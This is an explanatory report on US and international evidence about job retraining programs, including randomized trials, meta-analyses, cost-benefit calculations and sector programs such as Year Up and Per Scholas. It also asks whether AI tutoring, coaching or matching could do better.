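# Can AI-delivered retraining succeed where most job training programs had small effects?

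## What counts as retraining, and what counts as success?

Job retraining is help for adults moving into a new kind of work or a better-paid job. It is part of what economists call workforce development, which *Workforce Development in the US* (Holzer, 2025) defines as job training plus services such as career counseling and help with job search. Holzer's definition of job training covers any education after high school, short of a bachelor's degree, that teaches skills directly for the labor market. In the United States, colleges provide the most job training, and nonprofits and employers also provide some. Students, employers and every level of government pay for it.

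Worry that artificial intelligence will eliminate jobs has revived policy debate about retraining, and AI might also do some of the teaching and advising. Past retraining programs have had modest effects. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, pooled 56 randomized US studies for Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* (August 2026). They found that an offer of training raised earnings by roughly $1,000 a year on average.

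### The kinds of help

According to Barnow and Smith (2016), in *Employment and Training Programs*, fewer than half of the adults who left the main federal training program between 2002 and 2005 had received classroom training, and the share ranged from 14 percent in one state to 96 percent in another. A typical classroom course is short and leads to one occupation. Michigan Public's *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify* (2026) describes an unemployed mother of two who hopes such a course will lead to a $20-an-hour job at a nearby nursing home. Since July 1, 2026, low-income students have been able to use Pell Grants, the main federal scholarship for undergraduates, for courses of 8 to 14 weeks and 150 to 599 hours. Few courses yet meet the other conditions, such as training students for a field in demand.

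In on-the-job training, an employer hires someone and teaches them the work, and the government refunds part of the wage. The refund was long capped at half the wage for up to six months, but current law allows up to 75 percent. On-the-job training made up less than a tenth of federally funded training in 2023–24.

A sector program trains people for jobs in one high-demand industry, designs the course with employers there, and places graduates with them. Project QUEST in San Antonio, for instance, supports adults through community college courses for jobs that local employers, many in health care, need to fill. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* contrasts this approach with traditional training, which lacks the explicit focus on what employers want. The strongest sector programs also screen applicants hard, so their results may not apply to people who wouldn't be admitted.

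In job-search assistance, staff help people look for work through counseling, advice on applications and referrals to vacancies, but they don't teach an occupation. Some versions make attendance compulsory. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) studies one that requires people drawing unemployment insurance to use reemployment services and checks that they still qualify for benefits.

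One person may pass through several of these. Jacobs, in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, follows an invented worker, Tony, who loses his job at an Ohio auto-parts plant after it brings in robots. At the local job center, Tony takes tests in reading, math and problem-solving, and a counselor goes through labor market data with him and suggests a skilled trade or medical assisting. He then goes straight to job-search assistance or on-the-job training if he needs a wage soon, or takes a longer course at a community college if he can wait.

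The term "AI-delivered retraining" covers three ways AI could enter Tony's story. AI tutoring is software that teaches the skill, adjusting to what the learner knows or answering questions in conversation. AI coaching or advice does part of the counselor's job, such as helping Tony choose an occupation, write an application or stay on a course he is tempted to quit. Algorithmic matching uses data on jobseekers and employers to suggest vacancies, occupations or firms. The term excludes recorded lectures on a website and courses about using AI at work that are taught by a human. Any of the three would be a sharp change for the public system, where by Jacobs's account almost 80 percent of training takes place entirely in person and just 7 percent entirely online.

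### Who enrolls, and under which laws

Congress passed the first large federal training law, the Manpower Development and Training Act, in 1962. In 1973 it replaced that law with the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, which gave control to cities and counties and paid for public jobs. The Job Training Partnership Act replaced that in 1982, dropping the public jobs and giving business a larger say. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) opened job centers to all adults and gave trainees vouchers for approved courses. Its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), still funds most public training and job centers. WIOA's authorization ran out after 2020, and Congress extended it through yearly funding bills (Congressional Research Service, *The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and the One-Stop Delivery System*, 2022). A bill to update it cleared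 a House committee on a 19–14 party-line vote in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *GOP Workforce Training Bill Advances Through House Committee*, 2026).

Congress meant the 1962 law for workers who had lost jobs to automation, but the expected job losses did not occur, and the program soon turned to the poor. Later programs mostly did the same. Barnow and Smith report that among people who left WIA's adult program after training in 2012–13, 61 percent had low incomes and only about one in ten had a bachelor's degree. WIA ran a separate program for displaced workers, meaning people who have lost an established job through a layoff, a plant closure or a shift in trade or technology. Those who took training had earned more than the adult program's trainees, but still averaged only about $8,300 a quarter, or some $33,000 a year, before they enrolled.

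The randomized trials are skewed in the same way. Work Shift, a news outlet that covers job training, reports that participants in the trials Roodman and Massenkoff pooled were mostly low-income and young, and that they trained for about six months for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder. These trials are good evidence about a 23-year-old moving from retail into IT support, but weak evidence about a 50-year-old accountant, who may need years of training to get back to the same salary.

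### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Published government figures on how trainees do after they finish tend to look good. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, notes that in 2023, 70 percent of participants in the core WIOA programs had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after leaving. That figure doesn't show how many would have had jobs without the training.

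People tend to sign up for training just after their earnings have fallen, often because of that fall, which economists call the earnings dip. Some of the fall is temporary, so earnings would partly recover without any program, and a before-and-after comparison wrongly credits that recovery to the program. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analyzes over 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023. Most of the successful cases came from wage gains rather than a change of occupation, and the paper notes that those gains may have been people returning to their old earnings.

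Comparing trainees with people who never applied doesn't fix this. Applicants may be more motivated than others who lost jobs at the same time, and so would have done better even without training. Or they may apply because they expect to fail on their own. D'Amico (2006), in *What's Known About the Effects of Publicly-Funded Employment and Training Programs*, points out that the direction of the error is impossible to know in advance. Program staff also choose whom to admit. Since the 1960s critics have accused them of "creaming", or picking applicants who would do well with or without help, and official targets for graduates' employment give staff a reason to do it.

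A randomized trial deals with all of this by holding a lottery among eligible applicants. Winners get an offer of the program; losers form the control group. Because only chance separates the two groups, both contain similar shares of the motivated and the desperate, and both recover from the same dip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial produces these average yearly earnings:

| | Before | After | Change |
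|---|---|---|---|
| Offered training | $20,000 | $26,000 | +$6,000 |
| Control group | $20,000 | $25,000 | +$5,000 |
| Difference | $0 | $1,000 | +$1,000 |

Participants' earnings rose by $6,000, but the program caused only $1,000 of that. Their earnings would have risen by the other $5,000 anyway, so without a control group, a program with no effect could still have advertised a $5,000 gain.

Trials have weaknesses too. They are expensive, and local staff dislike turning away eligible people. A trial shows whether an offer worked but usually not which part of the program was responsible, which is a problem when a program combines courses, counseling and cash. Some programs must by law admit everyone who qualifies, so researchers can't assign places at random. Instead, they build a comparison group by matching participants to people with similar past earnings, age, location and other characteristics.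 D'Amico reports that across many studies these estimates are close on average to those from trials, though any single estimate may be off because datasets rarely include motivation.

### What a trial's number measures

The $1,000 in the example is the effect per person offered, meaning the average difference between everyone who won the lottery and everyone who lost it. It includes winners who never turned up. Dropping them would bring back the selection problem, because people who show up differ from those who don't.

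That makes the number depend heavily on take-up, the share of people offered a program who use it. If only half the winners enrolled, and the offer did nothing for the rest, the $1,000 average works out to a gain of $2,000 for each person who enrolled. This adjustment can go wrong when attendance is compulsory because, as D'Amico observes, some people take a job to avoid the workshop, so the program affects people who never attend.

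Some people in a control group find a similar course at a community college or get advice from another agency. The service contrast is how much more training or help the offered group received than the control group. If half the offered group trained and a quarter of the control group trained elsewhere, the offer raised the share in training by only 25 percentage points. The same $1,000 then implies about $4,000 for each additional person trained, if the courses were similar and the offer worked only through training. So a small effect per person offered can mean that the training was poor, that few people took it up, or that the control group got nearly the same thing, and each problem needs a different remedy. The last problem is a particular worry for AI tutors and coaches, since anyone in a control group can open a general chatbot at home.

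Results also depend on when earnings are measured. People in training often work less, or not at all, so their earnings usually fall behind the control group's at first. A trial that tracks earnings for only one year may therefore show a loss for a program that raises them in the third year.

### Four meanings of success

People who argue over whether retraining works are often using different tests, and a program can pass one and fail the next.

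Trials test whether the program raised earnings above the control group's. In the invented example it did, by $1,000. This is the minimum test, and a program that fails it has little chance of passing the others.

Repaying a program's cost is harder. The average program in Anthropic's review cost about $13,000 for each person offered a slot. If earnings rise by $1,000 a year, the gains take thirteen years to match that, ignoring interest. Much therefore depends on how long the gains last, but few people in a trial's first report have been followed for that long. The review finds that the government gets back more than half its spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefits, and that programs roughly break even overall. A cheaper program could repay its cost without raising earnings any further. This is one of the more plausible ways for AI-delivered retraining to succeed, since AI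 might cut the cost of teaching even if it taught no better than a human instructor.

A program can raise a displaced worker's pay without restoring it to its former level. Suppose a worker earned $60,000 before a plant closed and would earn $40,000 afterwards without help. A program that raises this to $41,000 passes the trial's test and may even repay its cost, but makes up only one-twentieth of the loss. Such losses often last. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (2011), describe long-tenured workers whose pay stays lower for the rest of their working lives. They argue that long, well-targeted training could recover much of the loss for those with the academic preparation for it, but that existing programs pay for too little training to do so.

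The last test is whether retraining could help enough people after mass job loss, the scenario behind much of the present interest in it. The number of people served matters as much as the gain per person. Jacobs estimates that about 500,000 people a year take part in WIOA's adult and displaced-worker streams, and that about 200,000 of them receive training vouchers. If every voucher raised the holder's chance of employment by the two to three percentage points that Anthropic's review reports for the average trial, an extra 4,000 to 6,000 people a year would be in work. Even that could be an overestimate, because when many people are competing for jobs, some trainees may take jobs that other jobseekers would have got. Roodman and Massenkoff write that the effects of today's programs "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

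## Did decades of job training mostly fail?

Critics in Washington have long argued that job training fails. In *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described disappointing early results from a trial of Workforce Investment Act services as part of "a decades-long trend of ineffective employment and training programs". Many economists judge the same record less harshly. On average across trials, ordinary training has raised adults' employment and earnings a little. Results are worse for teenagers and people in their early twenties, and one large national trial found that training probably lowered some young men's earnings.

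Whether that adds up to failure depends on how big the gains are, how long they last and what they cost.

### The 2026 review

The review by Roodman and Massenkoff is the most recent attempt to estimate an average effect across the American job training trials. In this meta-analysis, they collected the randomized trials, converted each one's estimated effect and margin of error to common units, and averaged the results. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an article on a machine-run site that audits documents, the 56 US trials date from 1973 onward and yielded 146 estimates, since one trial may report on several groups or programs.

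Published averages can differ by a few hundred dollars solely because of how they weight the trials, even when every calculation is correct. A simple average would count a trial of 200 people as much as a trial of 15,000. Researchers usually weight each estimate by 1/(s² + t²) instead, where s is the estimate's standard error (its typical error from chance) and t measures how much the true effect differs from one program to the next. In an invented example, a small trial finds a gain of $2,000 with a standard error of $1,000, and a large trial finds a gain of $500 with a standard error of $250. If both programs have the same true effect, t is zero, the large trial gets sixteen times the weight, and the average is about $590. If true effects vary a lot, say with t at $1,000, the small trial counts for much more and the average rises to about $1,020.

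Work Shift reports that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, extracted the programs' traits and impacts from the studies. This work is slow for people and easy to get wrong, because trial reports run to hundreds of pages and give results for many groups, years and data sources. A model could record the gain per enrollee when the review needs the gain per person offered training, or confuse quarterly earnings with annual earnings. Scattered errors would mostly add noise, but a consistent error would shift the average.

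Anthropic, the AI company that published the review, has a stake in the subject, but the direction of any bias isn't obvious. A company whose products may displace workers would presumably like to report that retraining can help them find new work, yet Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that existing programs would probably fall short. But they mainly recommend spending more on testing promising programs, and Anthropic runs a research fund for such questions. Readers' main protection against bias is that the underlying trials are public and older than the company.

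The review covers stand-alone programs and leaves out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational tracks in high schools. In *Workforce Development in the United States*, Holzer (2026) identifies three categories as most important: colleges, especially community colleges; other public and private training, including sector programs; and learning on the job, including apprenticeship. The review's pooled average mainly covers the second, so it can't show whether a two-year nursing degree or an electrician's apprenticeship pays off.

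In Anthropic's summary, an offer of training raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Work Shift, describing the same report, gives about two points and $800. The summaries most likely differ because they cover different years. For programs that mainly provide training, The Stochastic Parrot gives an employment gain of 2.8 points in the second year after people entered the trials and 1.7 points in years three to five. The second-year gain fits Anthropic's range, and an average over the whole period would be near Work Shift's two points.

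The timing explanation also implies that about two-fifths of the employment gain had disappeared by the later years. Some of that drop may not be real, since fewer trials follow people for five years and those that do may have tested different programs. Still, fading gains are a serious problem for the cost-benefit results.

### How long must a gain last?

Gains of $1,000 a year repay the average program's $13,000 cost in 13 years, ignoring interest. Economists discount future money because a dollar today can be invested, and at a discount rate of 3 percent, repayment takes about 17 years. If the gain instead shrinks by a tenth every year, the total never exceeds $10,000, however long people work.

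Roodman and Massenkoff judge that programs roughly break even. The Stochastic Parrot puts the discounted lifetime earnings gain from training programs in the review at $14,146, which is close to the cost. (The figure for sector programs is $60,319.) At a 3 percent discount rate, a steady gain of $1,000 a year would take nearly 19 years to reach $14,146, and few trials have followed anyone for that long. The break-even result therefore depends partly on a forecast, and a moderately lower forecast would turn it into a loss.

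The government recovers more than half its spending out of the trainees' gains, because they pay more tax and lose some benefits when their earnings rise. Suppose, in round numbers, that the government spends $13,000 on a trainee who then earns $14,000 more. The government gets $7,000 of that back, and the trainee keeps about $7,000. The public has spent a net $6,000 to make a low-income person $7,000 better off, which is about what it would have achieved by handing over cash. Whether that is a good result depends on whether one thinks extra work has value beyond the pay, and on how much the trainee gave up to spend six months in class.

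### Studies from other countries

Results from older American trials are similar to the 2026 average. Greenberg, Michalopoulos and Robins (2003), in *A meta-analysis of government-sponsored training programs*, combined 31 evaluations of 15 voluntary programs for disadvantaged people that ran between 1964 and 1998. Earnings effects were largest for women, quite modest for men and negligible for youths. They also found no sign that programs had improved over three decades, or that expensive programs did better than cheap ones. The finding about expense is encouraging for anyone who hopes to cut costs, although the programs compared differed in much besides price.

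The best-known international synthesis, *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015), is more favorable. It covers over 200 studies of active labor market programs, meaning training, job-search help, hiring subsidies and public jobs for unemployed people. It groups the estimates by how long after the program researchers measured employment. The averages below are in percentage points and come from the later published version.

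| Type of program | Up to 1 year after | 1 to 2 years after | More than 2 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Job-search assistance and sanctions | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Subsidies to private employers | 1.1 | 6.2 | 21.1 |
| Public jobs | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
| All programs | 1.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |

Training has little effect in the first year and a much larger one in the second, as expected from the lock-in effect, economists' term for the work and earnings people lose while in a course. By this measure, job-search assistance has little effect in any period, and public jobs have none. The 21.1 for employer subsidies comes from a handful of estimates and shouldn't carry much weight. Card and colleagues also found larger effects for women, for the long-term unemployed, and in recessions.

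This pattern weakens one common argument that job training failed. The WIA results that the Heritage Foundation cited covered only the first 15 months after people entered the trial, and many of them had spent part of that time in a course.

The training effect in the table is two or three times as large as in the American trials, partly because the two are measured differently. Most of the studies that Card and colleagues collected estimate the gain per participant, while Roodman and Massenkoff's average includes people who were offered training but never attended. Geography may explain some of the remaining gap, because many of the collected studies come from Germany and other European countries with larger and longer programs. The Roosevelt Institute (2020), a progressive think tank, also judged that American training seems less effective than training elsewhere.

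Research design may be another reason. Only about a fifth of the estimates came from randomized trials. Card and colleagues, like D'Amico, found little average difference between randomized and non-randomized estimates, though the most favorable long-run estimates could still reflect who signed up.

The Inter-American Development Bank's review, *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), reports effects close to the American figure. It covers 40 programs that taught skills to unemployed workers, and includes only studies that credibly isolate cause and effect, some of which aren't randomized. On average, the programs raised the probability of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points and wages by 0.08 standard deviations. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely earnings vary among the people studied, were $15,000 a year, the gain would be $1,200. Programs did better when they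 taught technical skills, combined classroom and on-the-job training, or had private companies as partners.

When a study reported effects at both six months and two years, the reviewers averaged them into a single figure. This keeps a much-studied program from dominating the overall result, but it combines the early months, when trainees are still catching up, with the later years, when the benefits arrive. If Card and colleagues are right about timing, the 2.6 points understate the later gain.

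The average effect is about as small in low- and middle-income countries, though results vary more. McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, found that vocational training raised employment by about two percentage points on average, and that many individual trials found no significant effect. In Turkey, a large trial of courses for the unemployed found an employment gain close to zero, far below what officials and applicants had predicted. A Colombian program for disadvantaged young people did much better. It combined a few months of classroom teaching with a few months of work in a company afterward. Attanasio, Kugler and Meghir (2011) found that women offered a place earned almost 20 percent more than those who lost the lottery, mostly because they got formal jobs, while men gained little. Formal jobs are scarce in these economies and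 come with contracts and social insurance, so helping people get them can improve more than their wages. Still, most of these trials enrolled young people looking for their first stable job, so they are weak evidence about mid-career workers changing occupation.

Public reviews of these studies tend to reach a similar conclusion in cautious language. What Works Growth's *Employment training* (2016), a British evidence review, found that adult training can modestly improve pay and employment. WSIPP's *Workforce Development Programs*, from Washington State's policy institute, calculated benefits and costs separately for each type of program and found that some approaches work for some groups while others do not. An average effect of two points can come from many programs that each help a little or from a few good programs among many that do nothing, and these cases call for very different policies.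 The American record looks more like the second case, since Work Shift reports that a few sector programs raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

### The Job Training Partnership Act trial

Two national trials give a clearer picture than averages of what happened to particular people. The first covered the main federal training program of the 1980s, which served low-income adults and young people who had left school.

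Between November 1987 and September 1989, researchers ran a lottery among about 21,000 applicants at 16 local agencies around the country. Before the lottery, agency staff interviewed each applicant and recommended services such as classroom courses, on-the-job training or help with job search. Two-thirds of the applicants got an offer of a place in the program. The other third couldn't enter it for 18 months, though many found help elsewhere. Roughly two-thirds of the adults with an offer enrolled.

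The choice of sites is the design's main weakness. Agencies had to volunteer, and most of those the researchers approached declined. The 16 that agreed may have been better run than average, or less busy.

Bloom, Orr and colleagues (1997) followed nearly 16,000 of these people for 30 months in *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs*. The gains below are 30-month totals per person offered training, in dollars of the time.

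| Group | Effect on earnings over 30 months | As a share of control group earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Adult women | +$1,176 | +9.6% |
| Adult men | +$978 | +5.3% |
| Young women (16–21) | +$210 | +2.1% |
| Young men (16–21) with no earlier arrest | −$868 | −5.3% |

Only the two adult gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Among young men who had been arrested before, the survey showed a large earnings loss but the states' administrative earnings records didn't, so the researchers could draw no firm conclusion. Women did better when staff had recommended on-the-job training or a mix of other services than when staff had recommended a classroom course.

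Prices are about two and a half times what they were in 1990, and 30 months is two and a half years, so the 30-month gains in the table roughly equal yearly gains in today's money, about $1,200 for women and $1,000 for men. Results from the 1990s therefore already showed roughly the average gain reported in the 2026 review.

Over the 30 months alone, the program's benefits exceeded its costs by about $500 for each adult who enrolled, because its services were cheap and the control group also used public money in other programs. Society lost more than $1,000 on each young woman who enrolled and nearly $3,000 on each young man. Congress soon cut funding for the youth program by about four-fifths and left the adult program mostly alone.

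The General Accounting Office (1996), the auditing arm of Congress, followed the same people for longer using Social Security earnings records. Adults offered training earned significantly more in some of the years afterward, but by the fifth year the difference was no longer statistically significant for any group. The gains may have vanished, as critics concluded, or they may have been too small to detect, since a gain of a few hundred dollars a year is hard to tell apart from chance in records this variable. Either way, nobody can cite this trial as proof of lasting gains.

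### Job Corps

Job Corps is a much more intensive program, so it is a better test of whether gains are small because programs provide too little training. It serves disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, who usually live at a center while they study for a high school equivalency diploma, learn a trade, and get health care and counseling. In the 1990s, the average stay was about eight months and the cost was roughly $16,000 per participant in 1990s dollars.

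The trial had an unusually strong design. Between late 1994 and the end of 1995, researchers held a lottery among nearly all eligible applicants in the 48 contiguous states, so the results didn't depend on which sites volunteered. About 9,400 people in the research sample were offered a place, and 73 percent of them enrolled. About 6,000 others went into a control group that couldn't join for three years. The study combined four years of interviews with tax records covering a much longer period.

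Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell (2008) found in *Does Job Corps Work?* that participants received about a school year's worth of additional education and training and were much more likely to get an equivalency diploma or a trade certificate. About 33 percent of the control group were arrested, compared with 29 percent of those offered a place in the program. Participants earned less than the control group while they were at the centers, but more afterward. In the fourth year, they earned about 12 percent more, according to survey data.

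Based on that fourth year, the evaluators' first cost-benefit analysis, in 2001, assumed that the gains would last for the rest of people's working lives. It concluded that society got back about two dollars for every dollar spent. Tax records later showed smaller gains than the survey had for the same years, and no gains for the sample as a whole after the fourth year. The revised analysis found that the costs exceeded the benefits, mainly because it no longer assumed that the gains would last.

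Job Corps participants who were 20 to 24 when they applied kept their gains. The Roosevelt Institute's *Lessons from Employer Power and Employee Skills* puts their long-run earnings gain at 7.3 percent, while most trainees showed no detectable effect after four years. Schochet's *Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Job Corps Program* (2021) checked tax records two decades after the lottery and found that this older group was still four percentage points more likely to be working and about 40 percent less likely to be drawing disability benefits. Teenagers, who were the majority, showed no such effect.

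Job Corps may work for people over 20. Evaluators looked at many subgroups, so one was bound to look good by chance. But the researchers had planned to compare age groups, and the age difference appears in several outcomes and has persisted for 20 years, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A plausible reason for the pattern is that older applicants were more committed and stayed longer at the centers.

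Roodman and Massenkoff count Job Corps as a disappointment, and Work Shift summarizes their reading as essentially no impact. That is fair for average long-run earnings, but it leaves out the earlier years of higher earnings, the fall in arrests and the older group's gains. For AI-delivered training, it may matter more that Job Corps successfully delivered and certified a year's worth of extra education, and this was not enough to raise most teenagers' pay for long. A tutor that taught the same material faster would have had the same problem.

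### Success or failure, on the same figures

Ordinary training for adults passes the minimum test of beating the control group. The Job Training Partnership Act trial, the 2026 pooled estimate and the reviews from abroad all show small gains, and chance seems unlikely to produce such similar results so often. Programs for teenagers mostly fail this test, at least in the long run.

Whether training was worth its cost is a closer call. Supporters can point to adult earnings gains in the 1990s that repaid a cheap program within 30 months, and to a break-even estimate for the programs in the 2026 review. Critics can point to the cost per extra job. With an employment gain of 2.5 percentage points, 40 people must be offered training for one more of them to be working at any given time. At $13,000 each, that comes to $520,000, or about half that after the government recovers its share. The two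 calculations are compatible because the first counts all extra earnings over many years, including higher pay for people who would have worked anyway, while the second counts only the extra people in work at one moment.

Gains of this size restore little of a displaced worker's lost pay, but they can matter a good deal to the low earners most trials enrolled. In the Job Training Partnership Act trial, women in the control group earned about $4,900 a year, so a gain of less than $500 a year was almost a tenth of their earnings.

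Ordinary job training falls furthest short as a response to mass job loss. The American labor force has about 170 million people, so lowering the unemployment rate by one percentage point means putting 1.7 million more people in work. If each offer of training raises a person's chance of having a job by 2.5 percentage points, that would take 68 million offers and nearly $900 billion, even if no trainee took a job that someone else would have got.

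## Why did a few sector programs succeed, and why did copies often fail?

A few programs, most of them sector programs, have raised pay by several times the $1,000 a year that an average offer of training brings. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews randomized trials of eight sector programs with 6,465 participants in all. Pay was 14 to 38 percent higher in the year after training, and it stayed higher in all three trials that followed people for at least five years. But when federal agencies funded and tested many more programs with similar aims, the programs increased the number of certificates people earned and usually didn't raise their pay.

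### From screening to follow-up

The clearest account of what a sector program does comes from the WorkAdvance trial. Four providers agreed to follow one model and enrolled 2,564 low-income adults between June 2011 and June 2013.

The model starts with screening. Depending on the provider, applicants needed reading and math skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, and some had to pass a drug test. Per Scholas, a nonprofit that trains people in New York for information technology (IT) jobs, also wanted a high school diploma or its equivalent. Applicants had to attend interviews and information sessions before they could enroll, which screened out people who weren't motivated enough to keep showing up.

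Those who got in spent 5 to 12 sessions, usually full days, on career readiness. They then took an occupational course of 2 to 32 weeks that led to a certificate employers in the field recognize. Staff kept in touch with local employers to learn which skills they needed, and recommended graduates to them. After graduates started work, staff stayed in contact with them and their employers to help with problems that could put the job at risk, such as childcare.

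### Year Up

Year Up, now called Year Up United, has the strongest results of any American program for young adults. It takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school but are neither studying nor working full-time. They spend six months in full-time classes on IT or finance and on professional skills such as writing and presenting, then six months as interns, often at large companies.

Participants typically got a stipend of $150 a week during the classes and $220 a week during the internship. They signed a contract about punctuality and conduct, and lost part of the stipend if they broke it. Each had a staff adviser and an outside mentor. Of those offered a place in the trial, 96 percent enrolled in training and 75 percent completed the program.

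In *Benefits that Last*, Fein and Dastrup (2022) followed 2,544 applicants at eight sites for seven years after a lottery for places. In the seventh year, people offered a place earned $8,251 (30 percent) more than the control group, according to a summary by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that reviews randomized studies. That implies average earnings of about $27,500 in the control group and nearly $36,000 among those offered a place. The percentage gain had been larger in the second and third years, at around 40 percent, but the dollar gain hadn't shrunk.

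Year Up's gains were large in all eight cities, so one gifted local director can't explain them. They were also large for participants with low high school grades, symptoms of depression or weaker commitment to training. But all of them had passed a screening that admitted only one applicant in six.

Year Up costs about $28,290 per participant. Employers pay 59 percent of that, or $16,700, in fees for their interns, and other funders cover the remaining $11,600 or so. In 2024 dollars, the full cost is a little over $35,000, according to Pathways to Work, a federal database of employment research. If employers pay the same share of that, the remainder is about $14,500, close to the full $13,000 cost of the average program in the 2026 review. Within five years, benefits to society had reached $1.66 for each dollar of net cost, so the case for Year Up, unlike the case for ordinary training,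 doesn't depend on a forecast. Year Up United cites a later update of the same analysis that raises the figure to $2.46.

### Per Scholas and WorkAdvance

Per Scholas is one of the few training programs that have succeeded in two randomized trials. The trials were about eight years apart, and both found large earnings gains. The first, which enrolled people around 2004, tested a course in repairing and refurbishing computers. People offered a place earned 35 percent more than the control group in the second year. By the second trial, WorkAdvance, Per Scholas had replaced much of that material with a broader 15-week IT course, and the second-year gain was still 26 percent.

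The other three WorkAdvance providers used the same model, but their results were much weaker.

| Provider | Field | Effect on yearly earnings, years 2–3 | As a share of control group earnings | Effect on share working in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | +$4,877 | +31% | +42 points |
| Towards Employment, northeast Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | +$1,532 | +12% | +18 points |
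| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transportation, manufacturing | +$870 | +6% | +23 points |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | Pest control, environmental cleanup | −$90 | −1% | +11 points |
| All four | | +$1,965 | +13% | +24 points |

Only the gains at Per Scholas and for all four providers combined are clearly larger than chance would produce. Over five years, people offered a place at Per Scholas earned on average $28,661 more than the control group. The program cost $4,459 more per person than the services the control group used. Across all four providers, earnings were still 12 percent higher than the control group's about six years after the lottery.

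The course at St. Nick's roughly doubled the share of people working in its field, from 10 to 21 percent, but jobs in pest control and cleanup paid about the same as the jobs people found elsewhere. Pest control workers averaged about $27,000 a year nationally, compared with about $63,000 for network administrators, one of the two most common jobs among Per Scholas trainees who went into IT. St. Nick's followed the same model as Per Scholas but picked a field with low pay.

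### Project QUEST

Project QUEST began in San Antonio in 1992. Its participants, mostly Hispanic women, study full-time at community colleges for one to three years, mainly for health care jobs such as nursing. Those who need remedial teaching get it first, and staff guide all participants throughout. QUEST spends about $10,500 per participant, not counting the colleges' own costs.

For the first two years, people offered a place earned slightly less than the control group, because many were still in class. By the sixth year they earned 21 percent more, and in the eleventh year they still earned 15 percent more.

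QUEST has the longest follow-up of any sector program, at eleven years, but its trial had only a few hundred participants, so the size of the gain in any single year is uncertain. The pattern over time is more convincing because the gains appeared when people finished their courses and then lasted eight years.

### Which part does the work?

Sector programs combine several things that might raise pay. They admit people selectively, teach an occupation, award a credential, introduce people to better-paying employers and help with problems outside work. None of the trials randomly withheld individual components, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence about which ones matter.

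The best-supported explanation for the successful programs is that they gave people access to better-paying work. In the WorkAdvance data that Katz and colleagues analyzed, people offered a place worked in 5 percent more quarters than the control group but earned 13 percent more. Extra quarters of work could explain the whole gain only if people earned more than two and a half times the usual amount in those quarters, which is implausible. Most of the gain must have come from better pay for people who would have worked anyway. People offered a place worked in occupations whose average pay was $4,789 a year higher than in the control group's occupations, and earnings gains were larger at providers that trained people for higher-paid fields.

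Moving people into the target field may explain only part of the earnings gain. To explain all of it, each move would have to raise earnings by about $10,500 a year. In the control group, people working in the field earned only about $5,000 more than those outside it, and even that may overstate the effect of moving, since stronger candidates are more likely to get those jobs. Providers may also have placed people with better employers within the field, or the training may have raised pay in other jobs. Survey errors about who worked in the field could also account for some of the difference.

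Selective admission alone can't explain the gains, because each lottery took place after screening, so the control group was just as capable and motivated. Selection could still make the gains larger if training helps only people who are ready for it. It may also help graduates get hired. An employer who knows that Year Up turns away five of every six applicants has a reason to trust its graduates, but members of the control group had no way to prove they had passed the same screening. Nobody can separate the effect of this endorsement from that of the training with the existing data, and nobody knows how much the gains would shrink if the programs admitted everyone.

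The evidence on skills and support services is weaker. Two of the WorkAdvance providers, in Ohio and Tulsa, at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs before training them, but found that this worked poorly and largely abandoned it. Later participants, nearly all of whom trained first, had larger gains, which suggests that career help without occupational training isn't enough. But the providers didn't choose at random who went straight to work, the difference could be due to chance, and staff also gained experience over the same period.

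Katz and colleagues add an economic reason to think that skills matter. Employers teach too few skills that are useful elsewhere because a trained worker may leave for a rival, and workers often can't afford to pay for the training. A program that fills this gap should produce lasting gains, while gains from spotting a temporary shortage should fade as other people train for the same jobs. The gains at WorkAdvance, Year Up and QUEST lasted five years or more, which fits the skills explanation better, though a longer-lived shortage would produce the same pattern.

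Credentials are the easiest part of these programs to count, but the evidence suggests they are the least important by themselves. Year Up puts little emphasis on them and reduced the share of people who earned an associate degree or higher, yet it produced the largest earnings gain on record for its age group. A much larger group of programs had the opposite result, increasing credentials without producing large earnings gains.

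### Credentials without higher pay

Two federal studies tested career pathways programs, which divide training into short steps, each leading to a credential, a better job and then the next step. The Pathways for Advancing Careers and Education project (PACE) ran separate trials of nine programs, including Year Up. The other study pooled 42 local programs funded by the Health Profession Opportunity Grants (HPOG), which paid for health care training. Four of the PACE programs also had HPOG money and appear in both studies. Together the studies included more than 23,000 low-income people.

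Juras and Buron (2021) report in *Summary and Insights from the Ten PACE and HPOG 1.0 Job Training Evaluations* that after three years, the share of people with a new credential had risen in nine of the ten evaluations, by 6 to 32 percentage points. Only Year Up raised earnings, by $1,857 a quarter. The other nine estimates ranged from a loss of $404 a quarter to a gain of $404. When Juras and Buron analyzed those nine together, the spread was about what chance would produce if the true effect were zero.

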